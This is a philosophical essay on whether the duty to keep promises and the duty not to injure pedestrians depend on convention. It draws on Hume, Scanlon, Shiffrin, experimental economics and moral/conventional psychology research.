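Hume had already ruled out self-interest, kindness and public spirit as an honest borrower's motive for repaying a loan, and Cohon explains that these motives don't account for keeping promises either. A trustworthy woman keeps her word because she thinks that she promised and that breaking a promise is wrong. That thought assumes a duty already exists, so it can't explain where the duty came from. On Cohon's reading, Hume thinks people imagine an act of willing an obligation because they expect promise-keeping to work like kindness, which needs no convention.

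Hume's argument depends on his theory that duties come from feelings, which many philosophers reject. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, also denies that it is unusual for people to change what they owe each other by speaking. A patient who tells a doctor that he may examine her permits what would otherwise be assault and gives up her right to complain about it. Few people find consent mysterious. A follower of Hume could reply that permission to enter someone's flat depends on conventions of property, but it is much harder to believe that a woman's right not to be touched depends on a convention. So Hume has not shown that words can't create duties by themselves, although he was right to ask how they do it.

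### Jokes, secret intentions and threats

Hume also thought the ordinary rules about promises show that people invented promising for convenience. A man who says "I promise" while secretly intending not to bind himself is as bound as anyone else, so the words seem to matter more than the intention. But a man who doesn't know what the words mean isn't bound by them, and neither is one who is obviously joking. Hume held that a speaker who means to cheat is still bound, even if the listener guesses his intention but accepts the promise anyway.

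If the duty to keep a promise came from something in the speaker's mind, a secret reservation should cancel it. The rules make more sense if their purpose is to let people rely on each other, since listeners can judge only by outward signs. Hume compared promises with sacraments. Theologians commonly held that a priest who secretly withholds his intention commits a serious sin and makes the baptism void. Hume thought this doctrine survived its terrible consequences because people care more about this life than the next, whereas a similar doctrine about promises would have caused too much trouble in this life to be accepted.

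Hume's last piece of evidence is that a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, but a man forced to promise money to a robber does not. Both men promise out of fear, so Hume concluded that only the public interest could explain why we judge the cases differently. This is his weakest example, because the robber created the danger and the surgeon didn't, and we can see why that matters without thinking about the public interest.

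The other examples show that a promise isn't a private mental act, but not that it needs a convention, because the expectation view explains most of them equally well. A speaker with a secret reservation gives the listener as much assurance as a sincere one, while an obvious joke gives him none. Only the shrewd listener is a problem for the expectation view, because he accepts a promise he doesn't believe.

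### Exploiting a shared practice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that promises couldn't exist without a convention. The second is that people must keep their promises because they have a duty to uphold the convention, or a duty to those who take part in it. The entry attributes only the first claim to Hume, who thought the duty to keep promises came from moral feelings that develop once the convention exists.

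In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls based the duty to keep promises on the principle of fair play. Someone who makes a promise uses the practice to get something she wants, such as a loan or a friend's peace of mind. If she then breaks the promise, she takes advantage of other people's willingness to follow rules that she won't follow herself.

Liberman (2020) raises a case against Hume in which a traveller borrows money in a remote town, promises to repay it and disappears. Hume wrote that anyone who breaks a promise must expect never to be trusted again, but the traveller will never need the townspeople's trust again. Hume can still say that observers would disapprove of the traveller, as they would of the sensible knave. Rawls can add that the traveller has treated the townspeople unfairly, because he got the money only by using the practice of promising, which they keep up.

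### Who is wronged

Scanlon and other critics object that on Rawls's view, Ana would owe her duty to everyone who keeps up the practice, not to Ben in particular. Nieswandt points out that this group would include Ana herself.

*Promises Practices and Reciprocity* illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose a man promises you that he will take you to the shop tomorrow. Now suppose he instead promises your sister that he will take you. The promised action is the same, and breaking either promise would exploit the practice just as unfairly. But if he doesn't turn up, he wrongs you in the first case and your sister in the second.

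*Promises Practices and Reciprocity* answers that the principle of fair play covers only half of what people in a cooperative practice owe one another. Those who benefit from the practice have to contribute to it, but those who contribute also have a claim to its benefits. Some benefits are general. Everyone who keeps promises benefits from living where people can bind themselves, and so has a claim that Ana follow the rules of promising. The rules assign other benefits to particular people. Only Ben may count on Ana's coming, because he can release her at any time, and a stranger who had counted on it would have no complaint if he did. So the stranger can demand that Ana follow the rules, but only Ben can demand that she come.

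This is a good reply to the objection, but it makes people's claims depend on their having contributed. A four-year-old whose father promises to take her swimming has a complaint if he doesn't, even if she has never kept a promise. Her complaint doesn't seem to depend on her contributing later either, because a child too ill to live to adulthood surely has the same complaint.

Nieswandt avoids this difficulty by arguing that the rule of promising itself specifies who is owed the duty, which is the person who received the promise. Practices differ in whom their duties are owed to. If a man deliberately injures someone, civil law treats him as having violated a duty to the victim, who can claim compensation. Criminal law treats the same act as violating a duty to the whole community, so a public prosecutor brings the case. Promising resembles civil law in that the duty is owed to a particular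 person. A four-year-old who is promised a swim can therefore be owed it without having contributed anything.

A critic may still feel that Ben's complaint doesn't come from a rule. If he is sitting alone in a waiting room, he is bothered that Ana said she would be there and isn't. Nieswandt can agree, since on her account Ana had to come because she said she would. The critic and Nieswandt would still disagree about whether her saying so would be a reason to come if there were no rule about promising.

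### Two strangers and a river

Scanlon tried to show that a promise can bind even without a social practice of promising. In a case that Liberman describes, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite sides of a river, and each has the other's hunting weapon on his side. They share no practice of promising, but they manage to communicate that each will return the other's weapon. If one of them gets his weapon back and then walks off with the other's, he seems to do wrong, though there was no practice for him to exploit.

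If the man never meant to return the weapon, his wrong is a kind of deception. Scanlon explains such cases with a principle that Lee quotes in *Scanlon's Principle M*: without special justification, it is wrong to get someone to do something by leading him to expect that you will do something in return, when you don't intend to and can foresee that he will suffer a significant loss as a result. But this principle doesn't apply to Ana, who intended to go with Ben when she said she would and changed her mind only when the lunch invitation came.

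Scanlon therefore added a principle of fidelity, which he called Principle F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its conditions. Applied to Ana and Ben, they are:

1. Ana voluntarily and intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will come unless he agrees that she needn't.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She acts in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to believe she has succeeded.
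4. Ben knows that she has these intentions and beliefs.
5. She intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. He knows that she has this further knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, Ana must come unless she has a special justification for staying away or Ben consents to her doing so. The second condition separates promises from threats. A neighbour who announces that he will play the drums all night leads people to expect it, but nobody wants to be assured of it. The last three conditions make the exchange open, so that Ben isn't just drawing conclusions from watching Ana.

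Scanlon defends Principle F with the test he uses for the rest of morality, which compares people's reasons for objecting to a rule. Ben has a strong reason to reject a rule that would let friends reassure him and then drop him for a nicer lunch. Ana has much less reason to reject Principle F, because she could have avoided the duty by saying "I'll try" or saying nothing.

Principle F applies even if Ben loses nothing by relying on Ana. In an example of Scanlon's that Shiffrin discusses, Harold asks his friend Hedda not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past, and she promises. Her promise won't change what Harold does, but it would still be wrong for her to tell them. This counts against the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, on which a promise invites someone to rely on it and breaking it is wrong only if that person suffers a loss.

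### The circle

Principle F runs into a difficulty like the one Hodgson raised for perfect utilitarians. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pressed this objection in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the reasoning behind it, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Ana has a duty to come only if she has assured Ben that she will.
2. Ben needs some reason to feel assured. Her present intention isn't enough, since he wants to know that she will come even if she stops feeling like it.
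3. The obvious reason is that she has promised, so she has a duty to come, and she takes her duties seriously.
4. But according to the first step, she has no duty until he is assured. He therefore can't use her duty as his reason for feeling assured.

Ben may have other reasons to trust Ana, such as knowing that she is fond of him and rarely changes her plans. These may assure him enough to create the duty, which then gives him a further reason to trust her. But this solution works much better for old friends than for the strangers at the river, who know nothing about each other. Scanlon needed the strangers' case to show that promises don't depend on a practice.

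Kolodny and Wallace proposed to combine the two views. On their account, people have a duty to keep promises because a practice of promising exists, and this duty doesn't depend on whether anyone feels assured. Ben knows about the practice, so he has a good reason to believe Ana. Once he believes her, Scanlon's principle applies as well, and if she doesn't come she will wrong him in particular, which is why he is the one with the complaint.

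This solves the problem, but it makes some wrongs harder to explain. The hybrid account can still condemn a stranger at the river who never meant to return the weapon, since deceiving people is wrong with or without a practice. But if he meant to return it, got his own back, and then noticed how good the other man's was, it seems just as wrong for him to keep it. Defenders of the hybrid account would have to explain this without saying that he broke a binding promise, perhaps by pointing to the loss he caused. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but argues that his theory implies that some people can't make binding promises when they clearly can.

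### Promises that nobody believes

Shiffrin thinks the circle arises only because Scanlon requires the person receiving the promise to believe it. She discusses his example of the Profligate Pal, a man who has borrowed money and failed to repay it so often that his friend no longer believes his promises. The man promises repayment again, and the friend lends him the money anyway. Since the promise gave no assurance, Principle F doesn't require the man to repay the loan. Scanlon admits this result seems wrong, and suggests the man owes repayment for other reasons, such as gratitude.

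Shiffrin finds this unconvincing. People don't usually show gratitude for a gift by giving it back. And the lender may say explicitly that the money is a loan, not a gift, while doubting that he will ever be repaid. It also seems harsh to say that a person with a bad record can't make a binding promise, because he would then have no way to show that he had changed.

She seems to be right. Suppose Ana has let Ben down twice before, and when she says she will come, he answers, "I'll believe it when I see you." It would be very strange if her record of unreliability left her freer to go to lunch than a reliable friend. Conventionalists can explain why she is still bound, because the rules of promising don't make an exception for people with bad reputations. Hume's shrewd listener is a similar case, and Hume's verdict that the promise binds looks better than the one Scanlon's principle gives.

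### Could people do without promises?

Shiffrin rejects the practice view as well as the requirement of belief. She objects that conventionalists treat promising as a useful invention that people could have managed without, and that they build their theories around deals between strangers. Promises are also common between people who already love and trust each other. Children, for example, constantly ask their parents for promises and remember them.

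She imagines two friends who are thinking of moving to the same city. One wants to go only if the other does. The second friend is inclined to go, but has attractive alternatives and may change his mind. If neither could do more than announce a present intention, the keener friend would be in a weak position. The keener friend might offer him favours to keep him interested, keep arguing for the move, or protect herself by giving up on it, even though moving would have been best for both of them.

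A promise ends this discussion. He can remain unconvinced that the city is the best choice and still give her the right to decide whether he may back out. This makes them more equal, at least on this question. Shiffrin argues that close relationships between equals couldn't be morally healthy without some way to give each other this kind of right. Since people are capable of such relationships, they must have the power to promise, whatever their conventions.

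The example explains well why friends need promises. It is less clear that the power to promise must exist because people need it. Farmers needed a way to rely on each other's help, and on Hume's account they invented one. A conventionalist could say that Shiffrin has found an excellent reason, perhaps even a duty, to create a practice of promising.

Shiffrin resists this, but says that if conventionalists accept such a duty, little of the dispute is left. The practice would no longer be optional, and its rules would have to protect the people who deal with each other directly. Nieswandt's view that human beings need some practices to live well already comes close to this. But the two sides would still disagree about people who haven't yet set up the practice. Shiffrin thinks the strangers at the river can bind themselves today, whereas conventionalists can only blame them for not yet having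 a way to do it. It is hard to believe that two people who have just met are to blame for that.

### What moves people to keep their word

Economists have studied why people keep promises that nobody can enforce. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one participant decide whether to trust another, who could then either cooperate or keep more money for himself. In some sessions, the second participant could first send the other a message. Many promised to cooperate, and cooperation was more common in those sessions. Participants who thought their partner expected more of them were also more likely to cooperate. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting other people down.

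Another possible explanation is that people simply dislike breaking their word, and also assume that a partner who has received a promise expects them to keep it. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Christoph Vanberg separated this dislike from the desire to meet a partner's expectations. Pairs of participants exchanged messages, and he then gave some of them new partners at random. The person who decided how to divide the money knew about the switch and could see what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch.

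In Vanberg's experiment, participants were more likely to cooperate with someone they had made a promise to than with someone who had received a promise from another person, even though they thought both expected cooperation about equally. If participants cared only about expectations, it shouldn't have mattered who made the promise. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

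Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found that expectations matter as well. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), they varied the likelihood that a random device would prevent people from keeping their promises, which changed how much their partners could expect. People kept their promises more often when their partners had more reason to count on them. Ederer and Stremitzer suggested that people care about someone's expectations once they have made that person a promise. This would also fit Vanberg's result, since his participants had promised nothing to their new partners.

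So Ana may be moved both by having given her word and by the thought of Ben waiting for her, but her motives don't settle what creates her duty. A man may repay a debt only because he fears his creditor, but he owes the money because he borrowed it. Both sides can also explain the results. Scanlon would expect people to care about assurances they have given. A conventionalist can say that people who grow up with a practice of promising learn to care about expectations that arise under its rules.

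The experiments are more relevant to Hume, because his second proposition includes a claim about motives. He thought that people would have no inclination to keep a promise if they saw no duty to do so. If participants disliked disappointing others, whether or not they thought it wrong, he was mistaken. But guilt usually involves the thought that one has done something wrong, so guilt aversion may itself be a sense of duty. The participants had also all grown up in societies where people make promises, so we can't infer from their behaviour what people would feel if they had never heard of a promise.

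### If Ana never promised

Suppose now that Ana never said she would come. On Monday she mentioned that she was free on Thursday afternoon. Ben said, "Good, then I'll tell my sister she needn't bother," and Ana smiled and nodded.

Ana probably has the same duty as before. Conventionalists don't require particular words. Nieswandt notes that a nod at the right moment can be a promise, so for them the question is whether people around Ana and Ben treat a nod like hers as one. Scanlon's principle doesn't mention words either, and all six conditions hold if Ana nodded to reassure Ben and they both understood this. Gilbert would ask whether they had openly shown they were ready to commit themselves together, which they arguably had.

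Shiffrin's account of such cases is the most realistic. She points out that friends rarely say "I promise", because the formality would grate. They make many smaller commitments instead. A friend who says "I'm going to that concert; I hope to see you there" has some obligation to turn up, though a stranger on a train who said the same thing would have almost none. A friend who wants to avoid the obligation has to add something like "but I can't commit". Shiffrin thinks these smaller commitments use the same power as promises. She asks why it would matter that someone had said "don't count on it" if people couldn't bind themselves by speaking.

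Suppose instead that Ana didn't nod, but Ben misunderstood her remark about Thursday, and the next day she learned from a friend that he had told his sister not to come. She hasn't intentionally led him to expect anything, so Principle F doesn't apply, and few people would say she had promised. But she now knows he is counting on her, and she can easily call him. If she calls on Tuesday, he can ask his sister again, and Ana has done all she needs to. If she says nothing until Thursday morning, after his sister has made other plans, she probably ought to go with him.

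If Ana had promised, a call on Tuesday wouldn't have been enough, even though Ben could still have asked his sister. That is hard to explain if her duty was only to protect him from loss. Scanlon can explain it because his principle requires Ben's consent, not just a warning. Conventionalists can explain it with a rule that only the person who received a promise may release the person who made it. They can also explain why friends in different places might draw the line between a plan and a promise differently, and why Ana needs to know where Ben draws that line before she nods.

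## Whether the duty not to hit a pedestrian depends on convention

Whether Ana's nod counts as a promise may depend on how people around her use nods. The driver is a harder case for conventionalists, because hitting a pedestrian with a car injures them however people interpret it. Still, the driver has several duties at the crossing, and convention plausibly settles some of them.

### Four parts of the driver's duty

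The driver must keep to the same side of the road as everyone else. Either side would do, so people could easily have followed the opposite rule, and in some countries they do.

He must also give way when it is the pedestrian's turn. Several rules about turns would prevent collisions, as the crossing game showed, though not all of them are fair. But no such rule permits a driver to run into someone who gets it wrong. Suppose cars have priority in this town, and a visitor who doesn't know this steps out in front of him. She has made a mistake, but he still has to brake if he has time to stop. The rule lets people predict who will go first, and perhaps determines who should apologise afterwards.

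How much care a driver must take is partly a matter of convention. Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, describe a road where the limit is 50 miles per hour and most drivers keep to it. Someone who drives faster might hit a slower car or a surprised pedestrian, and is unfair to those who obey the limit. If the authorities post a new limit of 70, driving at 60 becomes acceptable, because everyone can read the signs and be more careful.

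A speed limit can't change the distance a car needs to stop from a given speed, though. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes firmly, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. At 20 miles per hour he stops in just under 15 metres. At 30 he covers more than 13 metres before he starts to brake, so if a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, he hits her at about 28 miles per hour. A town that chooses the higher limit gets faster journeys and worse accidents. Different towns can reasonably make different choices, and a driver who keeps to the local limit usually isn't reckless. But keeping to the limit doesn't excuse him if he sees a child chasing a ball towards the road and doesn't slow down.

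Finally, he must not injure people just to save a few seconds. It is hard to imagine a town reasonably choosing a different rule, but a thoroughgoing conventionalist has to say that this duty depends on convention too.

### Is the ban on injury a convention?

Harman thought people had settled on a strong duty not to harm one another because rich and poor both gain from it. If so, the driver's duty to brake depends on an agreement with others. Differences in how much risk towns accept seem to fit this view, since each town's speed limit looks like a bargain between drivers in a hurry and pedestrians.

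One objection is that people would bargain over the speed limit only if they already counted injuries as bad. Harman can reply that they count injuries as bad simply because they don't want to get hurt, and they can want that without thinking that hurting people is wrong. So differences in speed limits don't show whether the duty not to hit a pedestrian depends on convention.

Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, gives conventionalists another argument by claiming that even the ban on murder is partly conventional. Murder is the intentional killing of innocent people, but societies may differ about what counts as intentional, who counts as innocent, and whether voluntary euthanasia is an exception. In some societies, rulers were reportedly allowed to kill innocent people, though private citizens were not. Verbeek concludes that the ban is universal only in an abstract sense.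 He is right that the details vary, but none of these variations would allow an ordinary driver to run over a passer-by to save a few seconds. Someone who thinks the duty is the same everywhere can also say that the rulers acted wrongly.

Opponents of conventionalism often appeal to places without rules. Imagine the first car ever to reach a remote valley, where nobody has any customs about traffic. If a villager walks out to look at it, surely the driver must brake, so his duty doesn't depend on traffic rules. But it might still depend on another convention, because the villagers presumably have a rule against injuring people, and so does the driver's own society.

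A better example would remove every shared rule. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors, from peoples who have never met, land on the same empty island. One wants to move a log and could save effort by rolling it down a slope, but the other is asleep at the bottom. Rolling the log still seems wrong. Harman could say that we are judging the man by our own rules. That is possible, but he would then have to explain why we apply some of our rules to the sailors and not others, such as the rule that people should keep to the right when they pass each other.

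The ban on injury also fits Lewis's definition badly, because it lacks a suitable alternative. A driver would want to keep left if everyone else did, but he wouldn't want to run pedestrians down just because others did. Violence can still sustain itself, because where everyone expects to be attacked, striking first may be the safest policy. Both peace and war may therefore be equilibria. So people could have followed a different pattern, but that doesn't mean it would have been as good. As Verbeek points out, people could call a cat by a 26-syllable name, but that would be an inferior convention.

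Most conventionalists don't try to explain all of morality. According to Verbeek, they generally agree that Lewis's analysis suits what Hume called justice, which mainly concerns property and promises. They also generally agree, he says, that broader moral questions typically fall outside it. Skyrms is an exception, and comes close to extending the analysis to almost everything.

Hume's reasons for treating justice separately support this restriction. He could find no natural motive for repaying a miser, but a driver who sees someone in front of his car has a natural motive to brake. Horror at the thought of hitting her will usually make him brake before he thinks about duty. This motive is much weaker when the danger is remote. A driver who is late for work may feel no horror at doing 40 in a 30 zone, which helps to explain why people need public rules about speed.

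A conventionalist might reply that people settled on not killing because it stands out as the pattern in which nobody gets hurt. Verbeek argues that this reply leads to a dilemma. If the fact that nobody gets hurt is already a reason not to kill, each person has that reason whatever the others do, so there is no coordination problem for a convention to solve. If it isn't a reason, people could have settled on a different rule about killing, which the conventionalist was trying to deny.

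Verbeek's own solution is to limit what Lewis's theory has to explain. The theory can show why a person has reason to follow an existing convention without showing that the convention is justified. This works well for the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but not for the ban on injury. Suppose a town had a settled custom of not braking for beggars. Drivers there would know what to expect of one another, but the theory would not explain what was wrong with the custom.

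### Do conventions create duties or only apply them?

A more radical challenge is that conventions never really create duties, even the duty to keep to the right. Monti sets out the argument in order to answer it. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Following a convention has no value in itself, so the fact that a convention requires something isn't a reason to do it.
2. A convention can therefore give a driver a reason to keep right only by making this a way of doing something he already had reason to do, such as not endangering people.
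3. A person can have a duty to do something only because there are suitable reasons for doing it.
4. So the duty to keep right is just what the duty not to endanger people requires on roads where others keep right.

The argument also covers customs that don't change what is dangerous. If people customarily stand up to honour the president, then standing up is a way of honouring her, but the duty to do it still comes from an earlier reason to honour her.

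The argument seems correct about keeping right. Monti thinks it fails for some other duties, and he rejects its third step. On his account, a person has a duty to do something when it is appropriate for someone else to demand it. His example is a building where the residents don't allow parties after 8 p.m., an arbitrary hour. Suppose a man tells his neighbour Ann at eleven one night to end her party because of the rule. Two months later, she tells him that his niece's birthday party must finish by eight. By making his demand, he claimed that residents could demand this of one another. Since he and Ann have equal standing, he can't object when she demands it of him. For Monti, the residents have this duty because they hold one another to the rule.

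He adds that it must be valuable for them to be answerable to each other in this way. Otherwise, people who demanded that everyone torture disobedient children would have a duty to do it. But value isn't enough by itself. Even if it would be good for residents to owe each other flowers on their balconies, Ann can't demand them of her neighbour until the residents, including him, have been demanding them of one another.

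The man probably doesn't have a duty just because he can't object. If he has scolded his neighbours about their parties for years, he would be a hypocrite to complain when they scold him, but perhaps nobody should have been scolding anyone. Monti's condition about value is supposed to exclude practices that people ought to abandon. But the more he relies on this condition, the closer he comes to saying that a practice binds people because it is valuable, a view he rejects.

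Monti's account suits the rule about turns at a crossing quite well. A pedestrian who never drives can't owe drivers exactly what they owe her, but one of Monti's examples deals with this. In a valley where noise carries between the high ground and the low ground, people on the high ground may not hold parties at night, and people on the low ground may not hold them during the day. The value of each group's restraint depends partly on the other's, so a resident who holds the other group to its half of the arrangement makes herself answerable for her own. Similarly, a pedestrian who expects drivers to stop when it is her turn is answerable for waiting when it is theirs.

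This account doesn't fit the duty not to injure people, and Monti doesn't say it should. He describes grabbing Ann's hand to stop her from beating her dog. The dog's suffering justified this, rather than the residents' habit of making demands on each other. If suffering is a good enough reason, Ann already had a duty to stop before anyone demanded it. Someone who shouts at the driver to stop is likewise appealing to the danger to the pedestrian. The driver may also have a conventional duty to stop, just as the building could have its own rule against cruelty to animals. But Monti classes purely conventional duties as non-moral, because they don't rest on independent reasons for the act. So even if he is right that convention can create duties, it doesn't create the most important duty at the crossing, which is not to injure the pedestrian.

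### How children distinguish between rules

People may distinguish injuring someone from breaking a custom whether or not philosophers can justify the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that young children see all rules in much the same way, as things adults impose on them. Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, doubted this. From the 1970s, he and colleagues such as Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana told children short stories in which, for example, a child pushed another off a swing or called the teacher by her first name.

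The researchers asked the children whether the act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. They also asked them to explain their answers. Most children said that hitting, stealing and destroying other people's things would be wrong even without a rule, usually because of the harm. But they said that chewing gum in class or talking without raising a hand was wrong only where there was a rule against it. Most children made this distinction by their fourth birthday, often earlier.

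On the standard view, summarised by Royzman et al. (2011), people see the wrongness of stealing or physically hurting someone as largely independent of their society's rules. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that researchers found similar patterns in Nigeria, the Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, but they dispute the usual conclusions.

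A more recent study suggests that children learn to make the distinction gradually. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* describes tests of 93 children at two and a half and again at three and a half. The children watched puppets cause harm, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly, and researchers recorded whether they protested and whether they thought the behaviour was acceptable. At two and a half, children who were strict about sorting were usually strict about harm and destruction too. The correlation was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it fell to 0.30 a year later. Children's early judgments about sorting also predicted their later judgments about harm.

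This may mean children start with a general sense that some things aren't done, and only later treat harm as a special case. If so, Piaget and Kohlberg were partly right about very young children. But a correlation can also fall because nearly all the older children condemn harm, which leaves little variation to measure.

The distinction is less clear for acts that don't obviously harm anyone. Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and others found that poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously immoral to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. In another study, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel mostly gave answers typical of moral rules when asked about calling a teacher by his first name.

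How people address teachers is surely a local custom, yet these children seemed to think of it much as others think of hitting. So people can see a rule as independent of convention even if it isn't. They might be making the same mistake about running over pedestrians. One reply is that people who condemn such acts believe they do cause harm. In an earlier study that Royzman et al. describe, concern about harm best predicted whether people treated spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings as moral offences.

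### When adults accept harm

Kelly and colleagues noticed that nearly all the evidence about harm came from playground offences such as hair-pulling, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each of them one of nine pairs of stories. For each story, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty, either 300 years ago, when this was common and legal, or in 2004. Many participants accepted the whipping in the past but not in the present.

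In six other pairs, the stories differed in whether the law or someone in authority prohibited the act. The table shows the percentage of participants who said the act was OK.

| Act | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing elite soldiers in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
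| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Authority clearly affected participants' judgments, even about hair-pulling. But in four of the six cases, most participants condemned the act whether or not anyone had prohibited it. Slavery was accepted by 11% of participants when it was set in ancient Greece and Rome, and by 7% when it was set in the American South. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but about nine in ten participants condemned slavery in both places. In most of the pairs, the order in which participants read the stories also affected their answers, and Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret this.

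Quintelier and Fessler discuss Fraser's 2012 objection that the participants might have been applying the same moral principle to different facts. One such principle is that harm is permissible if it is necessary for something sufficiently important. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only punishment severe enough to keep a lookout sober. If military authorities permit abuse in training, people may take this as evidence that soldiers need it.

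Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet had already published an experiment that largely avoids this problem. Both versions of their story took place on a ship in international waters in 2010, where the law allowed both whipping and withholding food as punishments. In one version, the officers always used whipping, and everyone on board thought it appropriate. In the other, withholding food was the accepted punishment. Participants were more likely to accept the whipping when it was the custom on the ship, although it was equally harmful in both versions. The effect was stronger when the story included more information about the local conventions.

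However, the sailor had been drunk on duty, and *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* objects that several of the original stories also involve punishing wrongdoers. Rules about corporal punishment plausibly depend on authority in a way that rules about harming innocent people don't. A drunken lookout has endangered his shipmates, whereas a pedestrian at a crossing has usually done nothing wrong. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza also criticised the original study's argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered them in *On the Morality of Harm*.

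Quintelier and Fessler also criticise the standard experiments because their questions usually change only one aspect of convention at a time. In one study, participants considered an angry student who drives through a crowd on a college campus, trying to hit people. The experimenters asked whether this would still be wrong if he lived in a place where everyone else did it. But participants could easily assume that people there still objected to it, so they may have condemned the student for breaking that society's rules as well as for hurting people.

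This is a fair criticism, but the experiment is hard to fix. To make driving into the crowd fully acceptable by local standards, the experimenters would probably have to say that the people in the crowd accepted it too. On most theories, a stuntman who freely agrees to let a car hit him has much less to complain about than someone who hasn't agreed. If participants then excused the student, we wouldn't know whether it was because of the convention or the victims' consent.

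### What these judgments can tell us about morality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that psychologists sometimes confuse two meanings of "moral". When these studies classify a judgment as moral, they distinguish it from, say, a legal or an aesthetic judgment, but they don't show that it is true.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the studies have identified two kinds of judgment. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood finds serious difficulties in distinguishing the judgments either by their form, such as whether they apply everywhere, or by their content, such as whether they concern harm. Sackris argues for abandoning the distinction because it may not correspond to any important difference in how people form judgments.

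The experiments could still affect the argument about the driver, because philosophers who think hitting a pedestrian would be wrong even without any rules often rely on how obvious this seems. Suppose researchers told participants from many cultures about a society whose laws and customs allow drivers not to brake for pedestrians, with nearly everyone's approval. One pedestrian has never accepted this, and a driver runs her over to save a few seconds. If most participants thought the driver had done nothing wrong, opponents of conventionalism would lose much of their support. If most condemned him, it would be hard to maintain that people think of all moral rules as local.

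Neither result would settle whether the driver did wrong. If participants condemned him, Harman could say that most societies have reached similar agreements, and that people apply their own society's agreement without noticing. If they excused him, a defender of fixed duties could say that they were mistaken, as people in slave societies were about slavery. A good argument that someone can have a reason not to harm a person he cares nothing about would count more against Harman's view than any survey.

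Conventionalists would have a stronger case if they could show that a change in expectations had made it permissible to run down an innocent person who hadn't consented. Such a change can make it permissible to drive on the left or at 60 miles per hour, because other people adjust and the danger falls. It is much harder to see how it could make hitting a pedestrian permissible, since the collision would injure the pedestrian just as badly whatever everyone expected.

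## How people extend unwritten rules to new cases

Drivers and pedestrians mostly know what to expect of each other because they have been in the same situation many times. But suppose the first electric scooter in a town reaches a crossing as a car approaches. Until now, only cars and people on foot have met there, and the cars have always given way. That pattern fits both the rule "vehicles give way to people on foot", which doesn't require the car to stop for the scooter, and the rule "cars give way to everyone else", which does.

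Ana and Ben could have the same problem. Suppose the clinic changes Ben's appointment to a video call. Among their friends, "I'll come with you" has always meant travelling somewhere together. Ana may think she no longer has to join him, because there is nowhere to go, while Ben expects her to sit beside him at his kitchen table.

Sugden pointed out that people who learn from experience still need to generalise from it in the same way as one another. More past cases wouldn't ensure that they do, since any set of cases fits more than one rule. So people need something besides past cases to work out how a convention applies to new ones.

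### What stands out

Lewis thought people follow precedent because it makes one option stand out, much as Grand Central Station stood out to Schelling's subjects. Suppose Ana rings Ben, the call drops, and Ana rings back. The next day Ben rings Ana, and the call drops again. They could continue the pattern as "the original caller rings back" or as "Ana rings back". Most people would find it more natural to carry over the role of caller than the name, so Ben rings back and Ana waits.

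Lewis admitted that a new situation resembles past ones in countless ways. Precedent is useful only if people tend to notice the same resemblances and ignore the rest. They usually do, perhaps because they have similar minds and grew up with similar examples.

Salience explains many small extensions that people make without thinking about them. It works less well when people notice different things, as when Ana remembers the bus journeys and Ben remembers having someone in the next chair. Salience can also only show which continuation people are likely to choose, not which one is better.

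### What the rule is for

Another way to extend a rule to a new case is to ask what the rule is for. In a 1958 essay, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought that general words have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones, which the words alone can't settle.

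The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in the clear cases. Suppose some townspeople want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep out monuments. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger has slept, but the rule was presumably aimed at people like the other man.

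Ana can find a good answer by considering the purpose of the unwritten rule. Friends go along to appointments so that nobody has to face them alone. Ben can feel just as alone in his kitchen, so she should go round.

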